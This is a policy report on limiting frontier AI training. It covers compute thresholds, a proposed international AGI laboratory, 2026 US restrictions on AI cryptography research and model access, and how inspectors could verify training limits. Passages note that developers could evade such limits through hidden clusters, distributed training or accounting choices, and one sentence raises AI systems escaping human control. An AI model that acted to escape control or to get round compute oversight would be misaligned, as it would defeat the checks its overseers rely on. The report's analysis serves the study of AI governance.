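| Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
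| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, including a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| Any system above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

He classes GPT-4 as strong only in generality, and a self-driving car as strong in autonomy but not generality. These categories track the danger more closely than a FLOP count does, but they are harder to apply before training. If a model expected to be strong in two respects turned out to be strong in all three, its developer would have trained it without the necessary approval.

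### Small developers and universities

Most academic work would fall well below these thresholds. In the draft treaty example, the hospital laboratory needed two governments' approval for a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is one two-hundredth of the amount that requires a training licence under ControlAI's plan.

A cluster of 500 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so a university with one would need a compute licence under ControlAI's plan and would have to check its users, even if they trained only small models. It would rarely need a training licence, because reaching 10^25 FLOP would take the whole cluster about 19 months at 40 per cent of full speed. Aguirre's reporting and remote-permission rules would not apply to a cluster of this size.

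Aguirre also proposes legal protection for small developers. He wants the makers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI to be liable for any harm it causes, even if nobody proves they were at fault. Developers whose models stay below a compute threshold, at least ten times lower than the ceilings, could stay under ordinary liability rules. They would only have to supply credible estimates of the compute they used.

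### One laboratory above the ceiling

Miotti proposed that only a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, be allowed to train models above the ceiling, which he then set at 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* proposes a similar international laboratory, called GUARD. Aguirre endorses that plan too, but thinks it would need even more political will than his own, in which nobody may exceed the ceiling until governments agree to raise it.

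Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that a single international laboratory would let research on controlling powerful AI continue without a race. Competing companies tend to favour more capable systems over safer ones. Because its competitors would be banned from this work, MAGIC could develop safer designs slowly. The research would take place in one secured facility, much as the WHO confines live smallpox virus to approved sites.

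MAGIC's computers would not be connected to the internet. Its scientists would undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not join similar projects after leaving. Scientists elsewhere could still study AI safety, and in some versions could use MAGIC's computers remotely under monitoring. Member countries would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as medical discoveries.

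Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single laboratory might slow safety research, because several groups trying different approaches would probably progress faster. They suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories could preserve some of this variety, though it would be harder to secure. They also warn that MAGIC might discover ways to get the same ability from smaller models. Anyone who applied those methods to the largest existing models could make them much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore have to vet its research before sharing it even with member countries, and this would limit what those countries received for joining.

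Critics of the exemption object that the hazard is the same whoever runs the system. The ceiling exists because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and an international laboratory would not either. If exceeding the ceiling is safe, countries will want to do it in their own projects, and if it is dangerous, MAGIC should not do it. They also think people would more readily accept a limit that applies to everyone than one that exempts a supposedly more responsible group.

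MAGIC's planned stopping rule partly addresses this. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that it start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to match their abilities with designs it could prove safe. It would slowly build more capable models only after succeeding. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough, which it could do because no rival could lawfully overtake it. Miotti adds that governments should regularly rehearse shutting down AI training and withdrawing models from use.

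These measures would reduce the dangers of haste and theft, which depend on who runs the system. They offer less protection if an AI system escapes the control of careful people. The stopping rule also requires a proof of safety that, by Miotti's own account, nobody yet knows how to give. If MAGIC applied the rule strictly, it might never build anything more capable than existing models. The exemption would then add little danger but allow less research than its supporters hope. If MAGIC relaxed the rule, the critics' objection would apply in full. Aguirre warns that people who have built a system at great expense will face enormous pressure to use it. Governments that had paid for MAGIC in the hope of sharing its benefits could put that pressure on its scientists.

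## Restricting AI research and model use to approved people in 2026

MAGIC, the proposed international laboratory, would reserve the most dangerous AI research for a small group of vetted scientists. In 2026 the US government tried a looser version with private companies. It reportedly asked two of them to leave one kind of research to a small team, and it decided who could use some newly finished models. It did not cap FLOP or chips in either case. Officials worried about a mathematical discovery and what finished models could do, and they had no good proxy for either.

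### The request to pause cryptography research

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep payments, messages and government secrets private. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had been testing unreleased models, and they promptly told the government. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

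Two days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking agency, had asked both companies to stop work on the subject. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, and the NSA had made the request weeks before. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that one motive was intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the work from the companies, which are responsible for their own security.

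| What the NSA reportedly asked | What the companies said on 5 December | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pause cryptography research | They test models' cryptographic abilities before release, and slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries | Whether either company paused, even briefly |
| Leave further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA | They have restricted access to the findings and consult the government on what to disclose | Who is on any such team, and who chooses its members |
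| No reported end date | No end date | What would end the restriction |

The companies also promised not to publish their methods, and to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause or mention the NSA's request. To the news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the statement appeared to confirm that testing continues. A day later, VandeHei still found it unclear whether all the companies had paused.

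OpenAI had reportedly restricted its own staff by then. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers not to put cryptography questions to the company's models and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The company moved the work to a "need to know" basis but did not end it. OpenAI has not confirmed this account. If it is accurate, OpenAI adopted something close to the small team that the NSA wanted, though the NSA's request may not have been the reason.

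### Whether a pause would protect anyone

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, objects to slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give others time to fix the affected systems, but she opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep a mathematical discovery to themselves. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

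Her argument depends partly on how soon somebody else would make the same discovery. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, but they have not said whether they found the same ones. Both companies also have unreleased models that few rivals can match. A pause could give banks and governments time to replace vulnerable systems if rivals are years behind, but if they are only months behind, it would mostly leave defenders knowing less than their attackers.

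The case for a pause is stronger now that the warning is public. On 2 December the NSA urged faster adoption of the newer encryption standards, and OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Further research might therefore add little to the warning while creating something worth stealing. Replacing the old systems would not protect data that has already been taken, and WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. But without further research, defenders may not learn which systems to replace first.

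The cryptographer Matthew Green had welcomed AI codebreaking in July, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He thought there could hardly be a better time for it, because the world was already changing its encryption methods and could test the replacements more thoroughly. This is a good argument for attacking proposed standards, since a flaw found before adoption harms nobody, but a weaker one for attacking systems that billions of people still use. A narrower restriction could treat research on proposed standards differently from research on systems in use, though a method that breaks one might also help to break the other.

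Anthropic gave outsiders more of a role in handling a separate set of findings. According to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026), the company privately showed its theoretical results to several cryptographers in November. When it published them, an independent group of experts announced that the results contained no practical break of the standards in use. Rumours spread while the work was secret, but after publication other researchers could check both the papers and the experts' verdict.

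They cannot do this for the weaknesses that alarmed the NSA, so everyone else has to trust the people who know about them. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said that the discovery is new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not give all the details yet.

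### The release restrictions of June 2026

The government had begun to control access to finished models six months earlier. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), on the legal site Lawfare, reports that developers would give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no mandatory licence. Just Security, another legal site, argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without Congress or an existing statute.

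On 12 June the Commerce Department used existing export control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. The restriction was based on nationality. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the government cut off some of the people who had invented Mythos. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so foreign employees may need a licence to use something they helped build.

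Americans also lost access to Fable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that the administration revoked public access to the model. A rule aimed at foreign users can become a general ban, because a company that cannot reliably tell which of its users are foreign may have to shut everyone out. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* describes them as a handful of American companies and organisations that the White House had approved. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model, but did so at the White House's request after consulting its science and cybersecurity offices.

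By September OpenAI was choosing approved users itself. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. This plan resembles the free and inspected tiers of an allowance more closely than the June restrictions did, because the public would get most of the model's abilities and only the riskiest would require approval. The plan works only if OpenAI can reliably separate those abilities from the rest.

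### Criteria and appeals

Companies still have no public rule to follow. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In October, Conner listed basic unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unnamed models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

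According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He thought the government had dismissed the risks for so long that it had failed to prepare or to hire the experts it needed. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* also objects, arguing that officials can impose heavy penalties without fixed thresholds or published reasons, and that a future administration could use this power against a company it considered "too woke". Emil Michael, the vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has said that the government will probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate".

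Appeals are difficult because a company cannot easily show that officials misapplied a test it has never seen. An organisation left off the GPT-5.6 list, for example, had no published standard to meet. Courts offer limited help because the 2018 law behind most American export controls exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, but a lawsuit would probably have taken much longer than the 19 days that Anthropic's models were unavailable.

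Defenders of the government's approach cite the need for speed and expertise. VandeHei calls the NSA's involvement "smart, proactive thinking" and considers it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the strongest models. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said cooperation between the companies and the government is essential to national security. OpenAI said that government control of access should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best route to a wider release, according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

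Some secrecy may be justified, since attackers could learn what to look for from a detailed test for dangerous abilities. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how to challenge it. Tech Policy Press acknowledges that the trigger for a review might be classified. It recommends that officials combine any trigger with tests of dangerous abilities, checks for major changes after training, and authority to update the criteria.

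### What insiders gain and outsiders lose

The government can quickly impose and lift limits on who may research or use AI models. It restricted Anthropic's models ten days after the executive order, without having to install monitoring equipment or agree on a unit of measurement, and lifted the restriction on 1 July. By contrast, it withdrew its national chip quotas before companies had to comply with them.

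The restrictions affect some researchers more than others. Suppose a cryptographer at a Canadian university has designed a new encryption method and wants an AI model to search it for flaws. In mid-June she could not have used Fable 5, because she is foreign. At the end of the month she could not have used GPT-5.6 either, because her university was not an approved American organisation. In December she could use many commercial models, but their new safeguards might block her request, since testing an encryption method involves much the same work as attacking it. The joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic includes no way for outside researchers to apply for an exemption. Even WHO's smallpox rules, which keep outsiders away from the live virus, let them apply for fragments of its DNA.

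Employees of the two companies may be able to do this research with stronger models, and approved customers can fix their own systems before others know what to fix. This advantage may be reasonable if the approved customers run power grids or banks, but it is harder to defend if officials choose companies for their political connections. Outsiders cannot rule this out while the criteria are secret.

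Outsiders also find flaws that insiders miss. In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of the web, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers at the security firm Calif had found them using a version of GPT-5.6, and another firm, Wiz, had found them separately. If access had stayed with the first handful of organisations, Calif might not have had the model. But Free Press Journal also reports that attacks surged and some organisations took their websites offline, the kind of harm the restrictions were meant to prevent.

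Compliance is hard to check from outside. Cryptography research with an AI model may involve only typing questions and reading answers, on chips that the company also uses for everything else. An independent inspector could see who asked what only if the company kept complete logs and gave the inspector access to them. Approved researchers who leave the team also keep what they learned, and no inspector can confirm that they haven't shared it.

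A limit on two companies also does not bind anyone else. OpenAI has released models that people can download and run on their own computers. A researcher could use one of them to find a weakness without being on an approved list, and could then report the weakness privately, publish it or sell it.

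## Checking that an AI training limit is kept

Outsiders cannot see what a company's researchers ask a model, but training a large model occupies many chips for days or weeks. Most proposals for limiting AI training therefore rely on controlling hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten compared how eight of them handle three verification tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden capacity. The proposals cover the first task in the most detail, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other two.

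### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

The simplest method is to send inspectors to a declared data centre to count its chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that governments could start this immediately if they granted access. As a last resort, the owner can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off, which works but prevents anyone from using them.

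If the chips keep running, inspectors have to distinguish permitted work from prohibited training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the owner record what every chip did and that inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The site would pass if the unverified chip-hours were too few for a prohibited run.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling, takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40 per cent of full speed, or 280,000 at full speed. Inspectors would have to verify just over 96 per cent of the month's chip-hours to rule out a violation at full speed. If the run could be spread over a year, they would have to verify 99.7 per cent of that year's chip-hours.

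Inspectors can verify an entry by repeating part of the training. During a declared training run, the owner saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors choose an interval at random, load the earlier copy onto a trusted machine and repeat the training. They then compare the result with the later copy, which should not match if the record is false.

Inspectors need not repeat everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

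**1 − (1 − p)^k**

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 checks would detect this with about 96 per cent confidence. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre.

Re-running is still at the research stage. AI chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a violator might exploit that tolerance. The trusted machine is a harder problem because it would handle one country's most valuable models, and a rival would have to trust its results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

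Inspectors could also measure electricity use and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could catch a government determined to cheat from power readings alone. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. Scher and Thiergart think this setup would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

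Whether such a limit is tight enough depends on the ceiling. At 40 per cent of full speed, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by themselves in about seven and a half months, but would need over 600 years to reach 10^27. Groups of 128 would therefore suit the higher ceilings proposed by Aguirre and ControlAI, but the draft treaty would need smaller groups or additional checks.

Hardware added to AI chips could do some of the inspectors' work. In one design, a secure processor beside each chip saves samples of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it may connect to. A protective case destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They also warned that most verification methods needed years of research. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described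 the solutions as unfinished.

Koopmanschap and Barten still consider this first task manageable, because inspectors who know where a chip is can always insist on turning it off. They limit that conclusion to specialised AI chips and leave open whether someone could also violate the limit with ordinary processors or gaming hardware.

### Following new chips from the factory

A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all the leading processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory, follow it through testing, packaging and shipping, and confirm that it arrived at a monitored site. If a factory refused, governments could cut off its supply of equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build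 a secret factory for leading chips today.

Chips could also report their own location. Each would hold a secret key and use it to answer messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent proves the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Scher and Thiergart identify the key as the weak point, since anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

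The United States is considering a step in this direction. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, though it was not yet law. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional committee's press release, says the bill requires location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version a House committee approved 42–0 in March did not force companies to build tracking or remote shutdown into their chips, and would have accepted some existing business practices instead.

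Trade records suggest how many chips the present system misses. According to *Data Insights* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price MIRI gives, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $3 billion would buy roughly 96,000 H100s. Together they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, though smuggled chips probably have many different owners. C4ADS (2026), which traced diverted chips through public documents, thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it examined only six months of records and counted only chips that the documents named.

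A register run by the United States and its allies would also leave out chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least nominally. China had just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, but a complete register would still need the Chinese government's cooperation.

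### Finding hidden capacity

Even a perfect register of new chips would not locate the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, counted as H100-equivalents. The percentage comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites when the world total was nearer 15 million. Coverage had grown to 46 per cent by 3 December 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent because the total is uncertain.

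Owners are easier to trace than buildings. Epoch AI used sales figures and company reports to attribute 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to named companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of a million H100s could reach the draft treaty's ceiling in 42 minutes.

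To find a data centre, Epoch AI starts with news reports, building permits and company statements, then examines satellite images for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. But Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

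Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, a site that size would reach the draft treaty's training limit in about three days. A site a tenth that size would need about a month and would be much harder to recognise.

| H100s | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres at least this large (2023 estimate) | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
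|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | No direct estimate | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 10 months |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is limited and comes largely from one image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its test and missed the few smaller ones. Recognising a data centre in a photograph is also easier than searching a whole country for one, and Epoch AI warns that its search may miss sites below 100 megawatts. But intelligence agencies may do better than researchers who use public sources.

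These figures show why detection fails before the other two tasks as the limit falls. Under a lower limit, a smaller site can break the rule, and smaller sites use less power, employ fewer people and resemble more of the buildings around them. Electricity records help little at the bottom of the range, because the United States alone has millions of businesses that might draw 100 kilowatts around the clock. The other two tasks, monitoring known chips and watching factories, do not get harder as the limit falls.

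A higher ceiling leaves more time to find and stop a site that inspectors have missed before it exceeds the limit. Suppose the site has just under 10,000 H100s, and other governments need eight months to learn of it and stop it. In that time it could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 80 times the draft treaty's ceiling but less than a tenth of the 10^27 that Aguirre and ControlAI propose. Satellites could therefore do much to enforce the higher ceiling, but enforcing the lower one depends on finding sites that satellites cannot recognise.

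All this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment would weaken every physical method. They also think inspectors could not fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal. They say researchers have studied concealment too little to be confident about this range.

A secret site that satellites miss would still need builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower schemes and interviews to work for many kinds of rule. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from illegal chip exporters and protect them from dismissal. The House of Representatives had not yet voted on it. Such a law would help against smugglers, but somebody who exposed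 a secret programme run by their own government would probably need protection from another country.

### Distributed training and small clusters

The draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s from monitoring, which is safe only if many small clusters cannot act as one large one. Combining them is difficult with ordinary training because the chips exchange updates after every step, over links thousands of times faster than a typical internet connection. Newer methods need much less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results.

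*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies linking their own data centres, which remain visible, and groups of people pooling scattered computers over the internet. Pooling threatens the exemption because a single cluster of 16 H100s needs about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but ten such clusters sharing the work perfectly would need six months. The draft treaty already forbids such pooling, but inspectors would have to discover that the clusters were connected.

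Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated such runs using results from published experiments. He found that linked clusters, each small enough to be exempt, could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling even after allowing for losses from slow connections. The largest published run of the kind he modelled used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the ceiling, so this conclusion does not extrapolate far from the evidence. His estimates for runs a hundred times larger are much less certain.

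Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) is more reassuring about the very largest models. Training over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used for leading models. That computing was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that internet projects would gather enough chips to catch up this decade. The lag gives some protection against breaches of a 10^27 FLOP limit but almost none against breaches of a 10^24 FLOP limit, which the largest internet projects were already approaching.

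Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would probably not expose a careful violator. He favours limits on a cluster's memory as well as its speed, a register of chips, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. A register is particularly useful because distributed training wastes some computing power, so it needs more chips than a single large cluster would. With a register, small laboratories would have to declare their chips but could still train small models without asking permission.

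### Checking without seeing trade secrets

Inspections could expose a company's code, its customers' data or the model itself. Under the draft treaty, inspectors from a rival country would examine training code, and owners might refuse this access even if they are obeying the limit. Cankaya and colleagues designed a system, not yet built, that would give inspectors evidence without the underlying data.

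This check relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Anybody with the file can recompute its hash, and changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash alone. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would compute hashes of the traffic and send them to the inspectors, while the owner kept the traffic.

Later, the inspectors would choose some of the hashes at random, and the owner would have to deliver the matching data to a secure facility. Machines there would check the data against the hashes, which would no longer match if the owner had altered the data. The machines would then re-run the declared work and report whether it complied, without showing the inspectors the data.

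The owner also needs to know that inspectors are not using the devices to spy. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a cable, would let the owner read everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it contained only hashes. Each side could check the other's equipment this way, so they would not need a processor that both trusted. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

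Their design would mainly stop anyone from secretly taking the results of prohibited work out of the building, but it would not directly prevent the work. Inspectors would still have to make sure the site had no other connections, and somebody would have to build the secure facility for re-running the work, a task Cankaya and colleagues leave to other researchers.

A government may refuse to let inspectors into military sites, whether or not it has AI chips there. Inspectors could settle some doubts from outside by checking satellite images, power supplies and purchase records. Similar disputes arose over undeclared sites in Iran, and the 2015 nuclear deal included a special procedure to resolve them.

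### The "Closing Window" argument

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. He lists 15 ways this could happen, including chips spreading too widely to track, dangerous training becoming possible on small clusters, and public dependence on AI making restrictions unpopular. He considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

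Barnett bases his argument on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model. The model is also just a file, about a terabyte in size for the largest that developers have published, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch every cluster that could run it, including small ones. He therefore wants governments to track chips, keep chip-making concentrated, develop monitoring technology, follow what new models can do and begin talks between the United States and China. He presents these as preparations that would not themselves halt AI development.

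The evidence on chips is mixed. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* shows that the five largest owners, all American, raised their share of the world's AI computing power from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's coverage of data centres has also roughly tripled since its first count. Both trends make most of the world's chips easier to monitor.

Barnett's concern, however, is the absolute number of chips that governments cannot track. A violator needs only enough chips for one prohibited run, no matter how small a share of the world's stock they are. The share outside the five largest owners fell from 37 to 29 per cent, but even if the world total had only doubled, the quantity outside them would have grown by more than half. Epoch AI's figures suggest the total grew faster than that.

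His argument about timing is harder to test. Barnett says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty makes it hard for any observation to show that he was wrong to urge haste. He describes the burden of preparing as relatively small, but he also proposes limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power instead. That would burden a university that wanted its own machines, even if governments never imposed a training limit.

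The bills before Congress suggest that governments can still act on chips, although their sponsors aim to keep technology from China, and a worldwide limit would need China's cooperation. Algorithms are harder to control. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. In about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one, a site with 1,000 H100s could do work that now takes 10,000. Satellites could not reliably distinguish a site that small from an ordinary building.

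## Whether training compute still measures dangerous capability

A limit on training compute can fail even if inspectors find every chip, because FLOP is only a proxy for danger. Better training methods reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability. By contrast, making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 193 separative work units (SWU), however good the centrifuges are.

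### Calculating training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes roughly two operations for every parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model. In training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

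Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, found that this estimate was only about 6 per cent lower than the result of a more detailed calculation.

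Inspectors can check an estimate of training compute against the number of chips and the length of the run. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at 40 per cent of full speed would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Where developers have published enough detail to compare the two methods, the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average.

Training compute does not measure a model's size. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) cite a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another model had 1 billion parameters but took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly nine times as much.

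### What European law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The Act does not cap the compute a developer may use for training.

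A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model that it considers equally capable. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments that took effect in July postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

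The Commission's guidelines explain what developers should add up. Synthetic data here means training material that an AI model generated.

| Computing spent on | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's parameters, including in post-training | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
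| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a stronger model whose answers this one learns from | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score this one's answers | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

These rules are practical, since nobody can reliably tell which public text came from an AI model, but a developer could lower its counted compute by publishing the data it generates. Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^24 FLOP generating private data and 7 × 10^24 training on it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer published the data, the counted total would fall to 7 × 10^24, although the model would be the same. Publication would also give the data to competitors, which is some deterrent.

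The guidelines also accept estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25. This margin matters little for a reporting duty, but a treaty that prohibited all training above a threshold would need a stricter rule. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

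### Post-training and reasoning

Post-training can add a lot of ability with very little compute. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on synthetic data, using about 2 per cent of the original compute, raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a standard mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent. Small models trained this way still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones, so the gain may not extend far beyond the test.

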